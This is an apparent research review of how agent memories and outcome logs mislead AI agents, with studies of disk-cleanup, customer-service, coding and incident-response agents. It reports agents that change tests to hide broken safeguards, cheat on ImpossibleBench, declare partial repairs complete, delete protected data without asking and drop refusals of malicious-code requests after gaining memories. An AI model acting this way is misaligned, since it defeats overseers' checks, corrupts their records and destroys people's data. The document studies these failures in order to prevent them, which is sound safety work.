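An agent may also draw the wrong lesson from a correct label, because chance can make a good action fail or a bad one work. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how 11 current models handle this. Each of 256 made-up tasks offered two tools, one that had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and one that had worked in 50% to 70%. A model wrote a lesson from one scripted run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full success rates and the result of the last run, and chose a tool.

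A lucky success with the worse tool had little effect on the models' choices. They chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and in 0.3% with an irrelevant note instead. A single chance failure of the better tool had a larger effect, with the models switching to the worse one in 11.6% of cases with the lesson, compared with 0.4% with the irrelevant note.

Results varied widely between models. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of the switches were defensible, because half of the tasks didn't rule out that the better tool had just broken. The effect was about four times as large in those tasks as in the ones that described failures as independent.

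The finding about lucky successes is reassuring only if the agent can see accurate success rates. In the disk log, deletion has the higher success rate, so an agent that checked a lesson favoring deletion against the log would find support for it there. Enlarging the disk also fails by chance to clear the alert in time in 10% of cases, and a lesson written after such a failure might well advise deleting files next time. Nakayashiki found that changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced this kind of error. With a short note that a single outcome doesn't show whether a decision was sound, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with instructions that were the same after successes and failures and let the model conclude that nothing needed to change.

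### Judging a memory by the task's outcome

Agents that prune their memories usually keep what they used in successful runs. AutoRefine is one such system. In the version that Wang and colleagues compared with their own design, a rule's score is the share of successful runs among those that used it, multiplied by log(1 + number of uses). In a disk log with 900 deletions, 98% of them recorded as successes, and 100 enlargements, 90% of them recorded as successes, a rule behind all the deletions would score 0.98 × ln 901 = 6.7 and a rule behind all the enlargements would score 0.90 × ln 101 = 4.2. An agent that drops its lowest-scoring rules would drop the enlargement rule first, even though it is the safer one.

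Even correctly labeled outcomes are a poor guide to a memory's value. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) studied 8,000 runs in which an agent based on GPT-6 Luna repaired software using one of three memory systems. The systems barely changed the agent's success rate, which ranged from 72.7% to 73.4%, compared with 73.0% without memory.

A language model then read the transcripts and checked, for each memory entry the agent received, whether the agent had acted on a detail that only that entry supplied. It traced the consequences of those actions to the end of the run. The model had the correct repair but not the test results for the agent's repair.

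Memories helped in 383 runs, 89 of which still failed, and did harm in 16 runs, 5 of which passed. "Harm" means a false lead or wasted work during the run, so those five passes weren't necessarily false successes. In one of them, a stored procedure sent the agent to the wrong part of the program, but the agent later found the right part by itself. An agent that stored this run as a success could credit the misleading procedure for it.

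Only 16 runs had a harmful memory, so the share of them that passed could easily be anywhere between about 11% and 59%. The pass rate for runs with a helpful memory is more certain. It was 77%, hardly more than the 73% for runs without any memory. About two thirds of the helpful uses were on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, so memory could not have improved the outcome on those tasks.

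Checking whether each entry was true would have caught few of the harmful ones, since the evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16. Another 10 entries made false claims but led the agent to something useful. Keeping only entries from successful runs would have removed 22% of the helpful entries with a known origin.

Tracking individual entries across runs worked better. In one system, two entries accounted for 7 of the 10 harmful uses, and the agent did harm every time it acted on either. An engineer could remove both, but only after someone or something had judged the steps of each run instead of its result.

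### When a memory conflicts with the task

Harm was rare in Xu and colleagues' runs mainly because the agent acted on at most about 4% of the entries it received. Most of the entries were irrelevant. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) tested what happens when a memory is relevant, clearly worded and wrong. Web-browsing agents received short notes that recommended a plausible but mistaken course of action, and each note stayed in view throughout the task.

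On a set of 77 web tasks, five models followed the mistaken note at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. More capable models were no better at resisting it, and their success rates fell further because they started higher. When Qwen3.5-27B followed the note, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 49% on the same tasks without the note. For the small Gemma-4-E4B, the rates were 21% and 23%. The two Qwen models recovered in only 7% to 15% of the cases where a mistaken note had led them off course.

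The researchers had chosen the 77 tasks because memory affected their outcome, which could exaggerate the effect. But they found the same pattern on 231 tasks they built without selecting by outcome. On those, mistaken notes lowered success by 10 to 26 points, and correct notes raised it by 26 to 31. The mistaken notes were designed to mislead, and the agents only browsed websites, so the 63% to 72% isn't an estimate of how often working agents copy bad records. But a false success in a real memory might be at least as persuasive as these notes, because it comes with a record of the action appearing to work.

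Telling the Qwen3.5-27B agent to verify a memory before acting on it reduced the damage from mistaken memories by 17 points, but it also reduced the benefit of correct ones by 11 points. At those rates, the warning helps overall only if more than about 39% of the memories are mistaken.

A better option was to let the agent try each task without memory first, and show it the notes only if it failed. With correct notes, Qwen3.5-27B did as well this way as when it always had them (53.7% against 53.2%). Mistaken notes could no longer mislead it on most of the tasks it could do without them. If the disk agent's own first choice were to enlarge the disk, it would consult its memory only for the 10% of alerts that didn't clear in time. In 1,000 alerts, it would then delete files about 100 times and destroy records about 5 times, compared with 50 if it always copied the deletions.

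## Correct success labels that teach unsafe habits

An agent can pick up a harmful habit even when every success label in its memory is correct, with each answer right or each customer satisfied. The harm comes from selecting memories by success alone and then using them on tasks where they do damage.

### Keeping whatever succeeds

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the usual rule for updating an agent's memory as

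new memory = old memory + (task, strategy), if task reward > δ,

where δ is the threshold for success. The rule sets a minimum for usefulness but no limit on harm.

A stricter success threshold doesn't supply the missing limit. In the invented disk example, the company could count an alert as a success only if it clears within two minutes instead of ten. Enlarging the disk would then fail more often, because the extra space sometimes arrives late, but deleting files would usually still pass. Deletions would therefore make up an even larger share of the memory.

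A small difference in success rates can compound into a large difference in what an agent remembers. Suppose the disk agent's memory starts with equal numbers of deletions and enlargements. Each round, the agent chooses between them in proportion to its memory, then replaces the memory with that round's successes. If deletions succeed 98% of the time and enlargements 90%, the ratio of deletions to enlargements grows by about 9% a round. Deletions make up 70% of the memory after ten rounds and 93% after thirty, even though every label correctly records whether the alert cleared.

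Cheng and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, untrustworthy strategies could take over a memory almost entirely. Selection alone can cause this only if the harmful strategy succeeds more often than the safe one, because it favours neither when both succeed equally often.

They use the term "agent memory misevolution" for an agent whose task performance holds steady or improves while its trustworthiness declines. The term covers more than the disk example, because the decline can appear on requests unrelated to the tasks in memory.

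### Trust scores under accurate feedback

To measure this, Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called Trust-Memevo. It has four series of harmless tasks, in science, mathematics, tool use and programming, each paired with a separate test of trustworthiness. The mathematics series has 2,150 problems and a 700-item test covering safety, privacy, truthfulness, robustness and fairness.

Each agent started with an empty memory. After every task it learned only whether its answer was right, and this feedback was always accurate. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent the trust test, whose results never fed back into the memory.

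The table shows the share of trust items that agents handled acceptably with ReasoningBank, a method that stores short lessons from past runs.

| Model and tasks | Empty memory | After all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, science | 80.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 55.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, tool use | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, programming | 46.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2, science | 81.3% | 79.8% |
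| GPT-5.2, mathematics | 69.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, programming | 84.6% | 84.4% |

All eight scores fell, but five fell by less than two points, and those small drops could be due to chance. Two other memory methods mostly raised the science scores. The evidence therefore supports a decline in some kinds of work, but not in all of them.

The largest fall was in GPT-5.2's tool use, mainly because its privacy score dropped from 89% to 49%. The agent also completed fewer tool-use tasks with this memory (44.8%) than without one (48.6%). Qwen3-32B's mathematics results are a better example of an agent becoming more useful and less trustworthy. Its accuracy on contest problems was 78% with the memory and 35% without, while its trust score fell by four points.

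The instructions that come with a memory can matter more than its contents. GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% on the science trust test by itself and 81.3% with ReasoningBank's memory still empty, presumably because of the method's instructions. A company that adds a memory should therefore also test the agent with the memory empty, so that it can separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the stored memories.

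### Credit that still depends on success

TAME is also the name of the remedy that Cheng and colleagues propose. Each memory has a score for how useful it has been, starting at 0.5, and a short trust note about possible risks. When a task ends, a language model estimates how much each memory contributed to the result, from 0 to 1. The score then changes by this rule:

new score = old score + 0.2 × contribution × (r − old score),

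where r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. For a new task, the agent takes the memories of similar tasks and uses the ones with the highest scores.

Estimating each memory's contribution is better than crediting all memories equally, because a task's result is weak evidence of what any one memory did. In a study of software repairs, Xu and colleagues found 71 runs that succeeded with a memory where all four runs without one had failed. The agent used its memory helpfully in only 6 of them.

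But r still measures only task success. In the disk example, if a memory of deleting files always gets full credit, its r would rise from 0.5 to 0.95 after ten successes. Over many tasks, its r would settle around 0.98, compared with around 0.90 for a memory of enlarging the disk, so the agent would retrieve the deletion memory first.

The trust note might warn the agent to check whether anyone needs the files, but the note doesn't affect the score, and the update rule changes only the score. If somebody reported two months later that records had been destroyed, the memory would keep its high rank and its original note.

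TAME did limit the worst decline. In tool use, GPT-5.2's trust score fell 3.4 points under TAME, from 76.2% to 72.8%, and 18 points under ReasoningBank. Adding a separate safety filter to ReasoningBank prevented any fall, though the score started slightly lower, at 73.5%.

Cheng and colleagues found that the trust notes added little when tested separately. After the first 1,000 science tasks, the notes raised the score by 0.7 points, or about 7 of the 946 trust items. After all 1,400 tasks, the score was 80.7% with or without them. Human annotators accepted about 92% of the 50 cases they checked, so the automatic scoring isn't precise enough to interpret such small differences.

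A direct fix would add a limit on harm as a second condition for storing a strategy. Someone would then have to measure the harm from each stored action. For deletions in the disk example, that means waiting for losses to surface or asking the files' owners.

### A refund and a high rating

One misleading success may be enough to change an agent's behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Language models played both the agent and the customers, and the agent stored each rating in its memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests.

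The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings and began to favour them regardless of what the customer had asked.

The rating correctly measured the customer's satisfaction, but it didn't include the refund's cost to the company. With only ten test requests, each one moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, so the jump looks more precise than it is. Rerunning the simulation without that refund would test more directly whether the refund caused the change.

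Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw the past success rates of various actions, along with three examples of success and three of failure, and then received a new request. In a medical case, reassuring patients had worked well before, so the agent told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the memory, but when they had it, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe responses in more than 60% of cases.

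These cases test memory and a narrow goal together, because the agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The researchers also built each case around a tempting shortcut. The result is good evidence that a record of past success can override a model's judgment, but it doesn't show how often ordinary records contain such shortcuts.

In a third experiment, a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B built a memory by working through 50 ordinary software repairs three times. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the memory, it refused all but one (99.4%). With the memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it wrote code that didn't fully meet the request.

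Part of this drop may come from the wording of the prompt. Without the memory, the agent got one line describing it as a helpful coding assistant. Adding the memory also added instructions to learn from past successes and use them to complete the current task. Those instructions could push a model towards compliance even if the memories were irrelevant.

Shao and colleagues then told the agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently.

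| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe responses in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The instruction has almost no downside, so it is worth using, but it restored only 28% of the lost refusals. A company that relied on it alone would still have a much less cautious agent than before.

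### Why a record of successes encourages action

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the effect of the memories from the effect of a longer prompt. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how many the agents carried out.

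With a fixed memory, the rate of harmful behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three sets of harmful tasks. Some of the increases were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 17% to 23% on 100 browser tasks. But increases in all 21 comparisons would be very unlikely if memory had no effect.

For agents that updated their memory as they worked, the researchers added a control in which they removed the memories and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of the 100 harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

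| Model | No memory | With memories | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Prompt length explained little of the increase in browser tasks. In household tasks, it explained about a third of GPT-4o's increase and none of Claude's.

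The memories contained nothing dangerous. In one household case, an agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved three lessons, about activating key components such as lights, locating objects, and breaking a task into steps, and used them all to plan to put the burning candle in the cabinet. Each lesson was sound for the tasks that had produced it, but none covered when to stop.

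Three annotators examined the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to lessons about how to carry out actions. In others, including 39% of Claude's cases in the household, the memory mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted output. Those agents may not have become less careful, since a formatting error had prevented them from doing the harmful task before they had the memory.

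If success means finishing the job, an agent that rightly declines a job gets no success label, and the storage rule discards the example. The disk agent's memory could then contain a thousand cleared alerts and no cases where it left the files alone and asked their owner.

Zhao and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adding examples of refusals on 50 harmful tasks. Harmful behaviour rose less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they began refusing those too. In the household tasks, mixing refusals with completed harmful tasks gave results between those from using either alone.

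Household agents that retrieved one or three lessons also behaved more safely than those that retrieved seven or nine. Retrieving fewer lessons is a simple precaution, though it gives up some of the benefit of having a memory.

In a run of more than 800 harmless tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful behaviour rose only from about 52% to just over 55%. It never returned to its starting level, but the increase fell far short of the extreme case that Cheng and colleagues describe.

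### Overbroad notes and overbroad use

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a harmless memory can cause harm. An agent can write a note that covers more situations than the original exchange justified, or it can apply an accurate note to situations the note doesn't cover.

Suppose an engineer tells the disk agent not to ask before deleting temporary files on a test machine. If the agent writes "don't ask before deleting files", the note is too broad, and better note-taking would fix it. That wouldn't help if the agent records the test machine and the temporary files correctly but later applies the note too broadly and deletes customer records without asking.

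The notes came from 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do list. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it faced a serious task where it should have asked the user or run a check first. The agent still had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions.

Across 300 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary question or check in 35% to 81% of runs with a memory, depending on the model and type of task, and in less than 1% of runs without one.

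In a task close to the disk example, a user whose storage costs were over budget asked the agent to apply rules for deleting old data. An optional check would show that the rules would delete eleven years of correspondence the company had to keep for a legal case. Without a memory, Opus 4.7 ran the check and stopped in all ten runs. When its memory held a note from a task where it deleted a scheduled job, it applied the rules immediately in all ten runs.

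The researchers also tried giving the agent the original conversation instead of its note. A transcript keeps the full context, so any harm it causes must come from the agent applying it too broadly. The table shows average results across the everyday and programming tasks in which the agent should have asked the user.

| Acted without asking | No memory | Original conversation | Agent's own note |
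|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Both problems are real, but how much each contributes varies by model. The conversation alone caused a large increase for Sonnet 4.6, and the note more than doubled that increase. The note added nothing for Opus 4.8. The later Claude models were much less affected than Sonnet 4.6.

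Of 599 notes, 93% granted broader permission than the original instruction, as rated on a five-level scale from permission for one action to permission for irreversible actions affecting others. But some of the users' remarks were open-ended, such as telling the agent that it needn't keep asking. An agent had some reason to take this as a lasting preference, but it made a serious mistake when it applied the preference to a payment run or a legal archive.

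Reading the notes isn't a reliable way to find the dangerous ones. Notes at the third level or below still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. A company would also have to test how an agent behaves with a note.

Notes can also distort the judgments that supply success labels. After users described being hurt by careless feedback and asked for rigour, Opus 4.7 wrongly reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes from users who wanted kindness had the opposite effect, raising the share of wrong mathematical solutions in which Sonnet 4.6 missed errors from 22% to 29%. An agent that grades work with notes like these in its memory could add wrong labels to a log.

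### From honest test repairs to hidden faults

A correctly labeled success can also teach an agent to create false ones. Liang and colleagues gave agents small programs, each with a failing test. Each program was correct and locked against changes, but its test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. Each agent did ten such repairs and kept notes, and a log that recorded all ten as successes would have been accurate.

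The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the locked program had a broken safeguard and the test was correct. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the fault. The table shows how often it instead changed the test so that the fault no longer appeared.

| Hid the fault | No memory | Original conversations | Agent's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
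| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Here the notes did far more damage than the conversations, which suggests that the main problem was turning the repairs into a general procedure. A typical note recorded that the program was locked, so a failing test should be changed. This fits the earlier evidence that agents often do better with stored trajectories than with stored rules.

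In one case, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to anyone whose role it didn't recognise. With notes, the five models hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs. In 30 of those, the altered test passed only if an unknown role could delete data. If an engineer later repaired the permission check, that test would fail, and an ordinary log would record the repair as a failure and the agent's work as a success.

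Opus 4.8's result depends heavily on which notes it wrote. It hid 8% of faults after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, with six sets of notes each time. Fable 5's result is also less certain because a safety filter ended 39% of its runs. Excluding those runs raises the share of faults it hid from 5% to 9%.

The same kind of notes increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of software tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's hardly changed (18% to 19%).

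These rates count runs that reached the message limit as not cheating. Among runs that finished, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95% and Fable 5's from 22% to 34%. Fable 5 was less resistant than the headline figure suggests because fewer of its runs finished.

### Checking before acting on a memory

Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with the task, the occasion and the person who gave it, and having the software that runs the agent ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They haven't tested either idea. Storing the context addresses overbroad notes, but it wouldn't be enough for every model, since full transcripts also led to harm. Requiring the software to ask should work even if the agent misreads the note, provided the software recognises which actions are irreversible.

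Asking about everything would make the agent much less useful. *SafeCommit* (2026) tests a more selective approach. The agent considers several situations that its memory could plausibly describe, and if they call for different actions, it checks the fact that distinguishes them.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one reading of the memory | 41.2% | not given here |
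| Act only when the plausible situations agree | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| Check the deciding fact when they don't | 2.6% | 97.4% |

The agent needed only about one check for every two tasks. The choice of what to check also mattered, because one general check per task left about twice as many unsafe actions.

In the disk example, such an agent could check each file against the company's list of records to keep before deleting it, but this wouldn't protect files that people don't yet know they will need.

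### How often working agents would do this

These studies gave the same model the same tasks with and without a memory, so a large difference is good evidence that the memory, or the instructions accompanying it, changed the model's behaviour. But none of them measured a working company's agents, and the researchers chose tasks where a bad habit would show, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a working agent does harm.

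Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, and in 20 of them it could take a serious, irreversible action that no earlier permission covers. It would act wrongly 16 times a month at Sonnet 4.6's rate of 80%, and once a month at Fable 5's rate of 5%. Laboratory tests can't supply the figure of 20, and a company with 200 such tasks would have ten times as many wrong actions.

Memories in real use may also have a weaker effect. The notes in *The Memory Trap* loaded automatically at the start of every session, while many agents search a large store and, like those Xu and colleagues studied, ignore most of what they find. But a company's notes build up over months, and an agent is likely to follow a short instruction that loads every time.

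Newer models may not remove the problem. Fable 5 resisted most of the notes, but GPT-5.6 hid broken safeguards in 96% of runs with notes from test repairs, up from 36% without them. It did this even though its notes about permissions were much narrower than the Claude models' notes.

A company can measure the effect on its own agent by copying the memory into a test environment and running the same tasks with and without the memory. Some of the tasks need to be ones the memories don't cover, such as a full disk holding legal records. If all the tasks were routine alerts, the agent would score well by following the unsafe habit that the test is meant to detect.

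## Incidents marked resolved and metrics read too early

Operations teams were recording which fixes worked long before agents had memories. An agent that learns from those records also adopts the teams' idea of success, which is usually that the service is running again.

### What "resolved" leaves out

An incident record starts with a monitoring alert or a user complaint. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* divides the work that follows into triage (sending the incident to the right team), diagnosis (finding the cause) and mitigation (restoring the service). Someone then marks the incident resolved and closes the record.

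Researchers tend to study closed incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, excluded those still marked "Active" because their records lacked full information on causes and fixes. The exclusion is sensible, but a harm that appears after an incident is closed enters the data only if somebody goes back and adds it.

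Of the 950 incident reports in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), 88% describe how engineers restored the service, but only 58% describe measures to prevent a repeat. Some companies may have taken such measures without reporting them.

The cause of a resolved incident may therefore still be there. Over a year at a Microsoft email service, 94% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. One kind, in which a network problem left messages stuck in a queue, occurred 22 times within a week. The Microsoft researchers' explanations include causes left unresolved after the first response and unreliable outside services. If engineers marked all 22 incidents resolved, an agent that treats resolved incidents as successes would count 22 successes for a problem nobody had fixed.

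A fix can also move the problem somewhere else. In a variation on the invented disk example, the agent moves files to another server and the alert clears. If that server's disk fills, its alert opens a new record, which the agent closes by moving the files to a third server. The log then shows two successes, although the company still doesn't have enough storage for its data.

A team could catch many repeats by reopening an incident's log entry whenever the same kind of incident returns within 20 days. At the email service, that rule would have caught 94% of recurrences. It wouldn't catch destroyed records, because a complaint about them looks nothing like a full-disk alert.

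### How an assistant finds similar incidents

Microsoft's RCACopilot, from 2023, shows the basic method. When an alert arrives, a workflow that engineers wrote for that type of alert collects logs, error messages and measurements. An embedding model, trained on the company's past incidents, turns this text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that similar incidents get vectors close together. RCACopilot then ranks past incidents by

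similarity = 1 / (1 + distance) × exp(−0.3 × days between the incidents).

It picks the five most similar incidents, each from a different root-cause category. A language model receives short summaries of these incidents and their categories, chooses the one most likely to share the new incident's cause, and explains why. It can also answer that the incident is of a new kind. An engineer reviews the answer. Past fixes reach the engineer separately, through the workflow for a known problem, which can include a suggestion such as restarting a service.

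The second factor in the formula favours recent incidents, which makes sense when most repeats come within 20 days but would be dangerous in an assistant that also copied fixes. In the disk example, yesterday's deletion would keep 74% of its similarity score and a 20-day-old deletion 0.25%. After 60 days, when half of the losses have surfaced, a deletion would keep less than a ten-millionth of its score. Even if the company corrected every old record, the assistant would still retrieve new ones whose harm hadn't yet appeared.

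RCACopilot's developers tested whether it predicted the category engineers had assigned to each incident. It scored 0.77 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy, but 0.53 when rare categories counted as much as common ones. Neither score depends on whether the eventual fix did harm.

### What newer assistants learn from

*OpsMem* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search when new evidence comes in during a diagnosis. It compares the symptoms found so far with stored patterns of failure, follows links from the best matches to past cases and diagnostic procedures, and adds up to three of each to the model's prompt. With one model, it identified the exact cause of 78% of 120 real incidents at Huawei, compared with 53% for the best alternative. It stores new lessons after each incident. Sun and colleagues scored the diagnoses but not the repairs.

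In *Incident Memory*, Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026) extract procedures from resolved incidents without a language model. They group the incidents by the measurement that set off the alert, the direction and size of the change, and the time of the week. In each group, an algorithm looks for steps that engineers often took in the same order and stores the longest reliable sequence as a playbook. Actions that are unusually common in slow incidents become warnings.

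Judging actions by speed is risky. In the disk example, enlarging the disk sometimes takes too long, so it would appear in many of the slow records. The system could then warn engineers against this safer action and recommend deletion. Agrawal and Suresh Babu note that hard incidents may simply take longer and need more unusual steps, so a warning doesn't prove that an action wasted time. They also say that the system can detect an outdated playbook only when fewer new records support it. If engineers follow the playbook, support for it in new records may never fall.

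In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have their agent write its own playbooks. For each fault it resolves, the agent also writes a detector, a small program that watches for the same fault and points to the relevant playbook. They compared this with other kinds of memory on the same sequence of 200 simulated incidents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

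| What the agent could consult | Incidents diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.7% |
| Past incidents, retrieved by similarity | 59.4% |
| Past incidents, chosen by the agent | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 65.4% |

The differences of about three points amount to five or six incidents and could be due to chance, but the drop to 31.8% is much too large for that. Once an early match looked relevant, the agent tended to keep pursuing the same cause even when later evidence pointed to a different one. It also spent much more time and text reading old records. Playbooks mainly saved time, cutting it by 52% on recurring faults.

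This system also keeps an outcome log, but the log's labels record whether a detector raised a false alarm or missed a fault. The agent treats an incident as resolved once no detector is raising an alarm. A separate agent writes the basic health checks, which protects against wrong labels. When a single agent installed 11 applications and judged its own work, it declared success every time, but only four worked. All 11 worked when a separate agent judged the installations.

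The separate judge doesn't help with delayed harm, and the experiment couldn't have revealed such harm because Li and colleagues removed the applications after each incident. A repair set to destroy something a day later would still have counted as a success.

### How benchmarks check a repair

The benchmark ITBench uses the simplest check, counting a repair as successful if the alert has cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. An agent with a memory would learn from these results to restart programs whatever the defect.

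Clark and colleagues instead check whether the fault has gone and whether the system is healthy, including whether users' requests succeed. Stratus, an operations agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 78.5% of the problems but both diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%, so about 30% of its successful repairs came with a wrong initial diagnosis. Sometimes the agent corrected itself during the repair, and sometimes it found a fix without understanding it. If the agent stored the first diagnosis with the fix, a later search would match new incidents to the wrong cause.

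*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a repair lasts. After the agent finishes, the researchers send traffic through the system for three minutes. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again. They check that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

Across 3,000 runs with ten models, 782 repairs were in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. In 507 failures, damage from the original fault remained, such as duplicate or inconsistent records.

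Agents also stopped too soon. Of the 1,638 runs in which the agent took every action in the reference solution, 672 still failed. About half of these failed only because the system hadn't recovered when the agent declared success. In most of the others, the agent broke one of the safety conditions, often by spoiling a correct fix with further changes. In tasks with several faults, agents declared 549 partial repairs complete, and at most 15 of those passed. A log based on the agents' own declarations would contain at least 534 false successes from partial repairs alone.

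In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) measure how agents' repairs affect users. They introduce about sixty faults in an hour and compare the number of slow or failed requests with the number in a run where nobody intervenes. A repair counts only if the symptom disappears and does not return. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

Some agents left users worse off than no action would have. With Kimi K2.5, an agent that gathered live measurements and made a single plan at each check-in caused 50% more slow or failed requests than no action. Fewer than 2% of its actions went beyond the services affected by the incident, so checking only for actions outside those services would have missed most of the harm. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same design did 6.5% better than no action. Each figure averages only three runs, and the test rate of sixty faults an hour is deliberately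 extreme, so the results don't show how often deployed agents make outages worse.

| System or benchmark | What counts as success in its tests | Check for later damage |
|---|---|---|
| RCACopilot | The predicted category matches the engineers' | None |
| *OpsMem* | The predicted cause matches the confirmed one | None |
| *Incident Memory* | The playbook matches the steps in later records | None |
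| Li and colleagues' agent | The diagnosis is correct and the fault is fixed | None |
| *SREGym* | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Watches for a relapse in some problems |
| *SRE-Marathon* | The symptom disappears and stays away | Within a run of about 90 minutes |
| *Incident-Arena* | The repair holds under traffic and protected data is intact | Three minutes of traffic, and a restart or repeated fault |

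None of them checks for damage days or weeks later. In the disk example, a three-minute wait would reveal about one in 40,000 losses. *Incident-Arena*'s data check could catch many more, but only if somebody had listed the important records beforehand.

### When the quick remedy keeps the outage going

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes outages in which a remedy that usually works keeps the system from recovering. In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a burst of traffic overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

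The loop often consists of retries, in which a program resends a request that got no answer in time. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls retries an excellent remedy for brief faults, and a log of individual requests would support that. A retry that gets through counts as a success for the program that sent it, but the extra load affects everyone else using the system.

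*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example of a system that can handle 300 queries a second and normally receives 280. If a brief overload makes every query time out, the senders repeat them all and the load rises to 560. The system is then too slow to answer in time, so the retries continue after the original cause is gone.

Such an outage may continue even after traffic returns to normal. Charapko (2024) describes a hypothetical system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a normal load of 750, which recovers only when the load falls below 500. That threshold fits a system in which every request is sent twice, since 500 requests and 500 retries use all of its capacity. Engineers would have to turn away at least a third of the normal traffic for a while. This remedy would at first look like a failure in a log that counts answered requests.

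Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched more than 600 public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* and found 21 metastable failures, most of which caused outages of four to ten hours. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or software releases, triggered about 45%. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service in a decade were metastable failures.

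*Metastable failures in the wild* (2023) describes another feedback loop with similar effects, in a group of servers that keep copies of the same data. When the main server briefly falls behind, the others keep requesting updates, and these requests stop it from catching up. *MetastableFailure (OSDI 22) 论文阅读* summarises a case at Twitter in which garbage collection (the automatic freeing of unused memory) amplified an overload.

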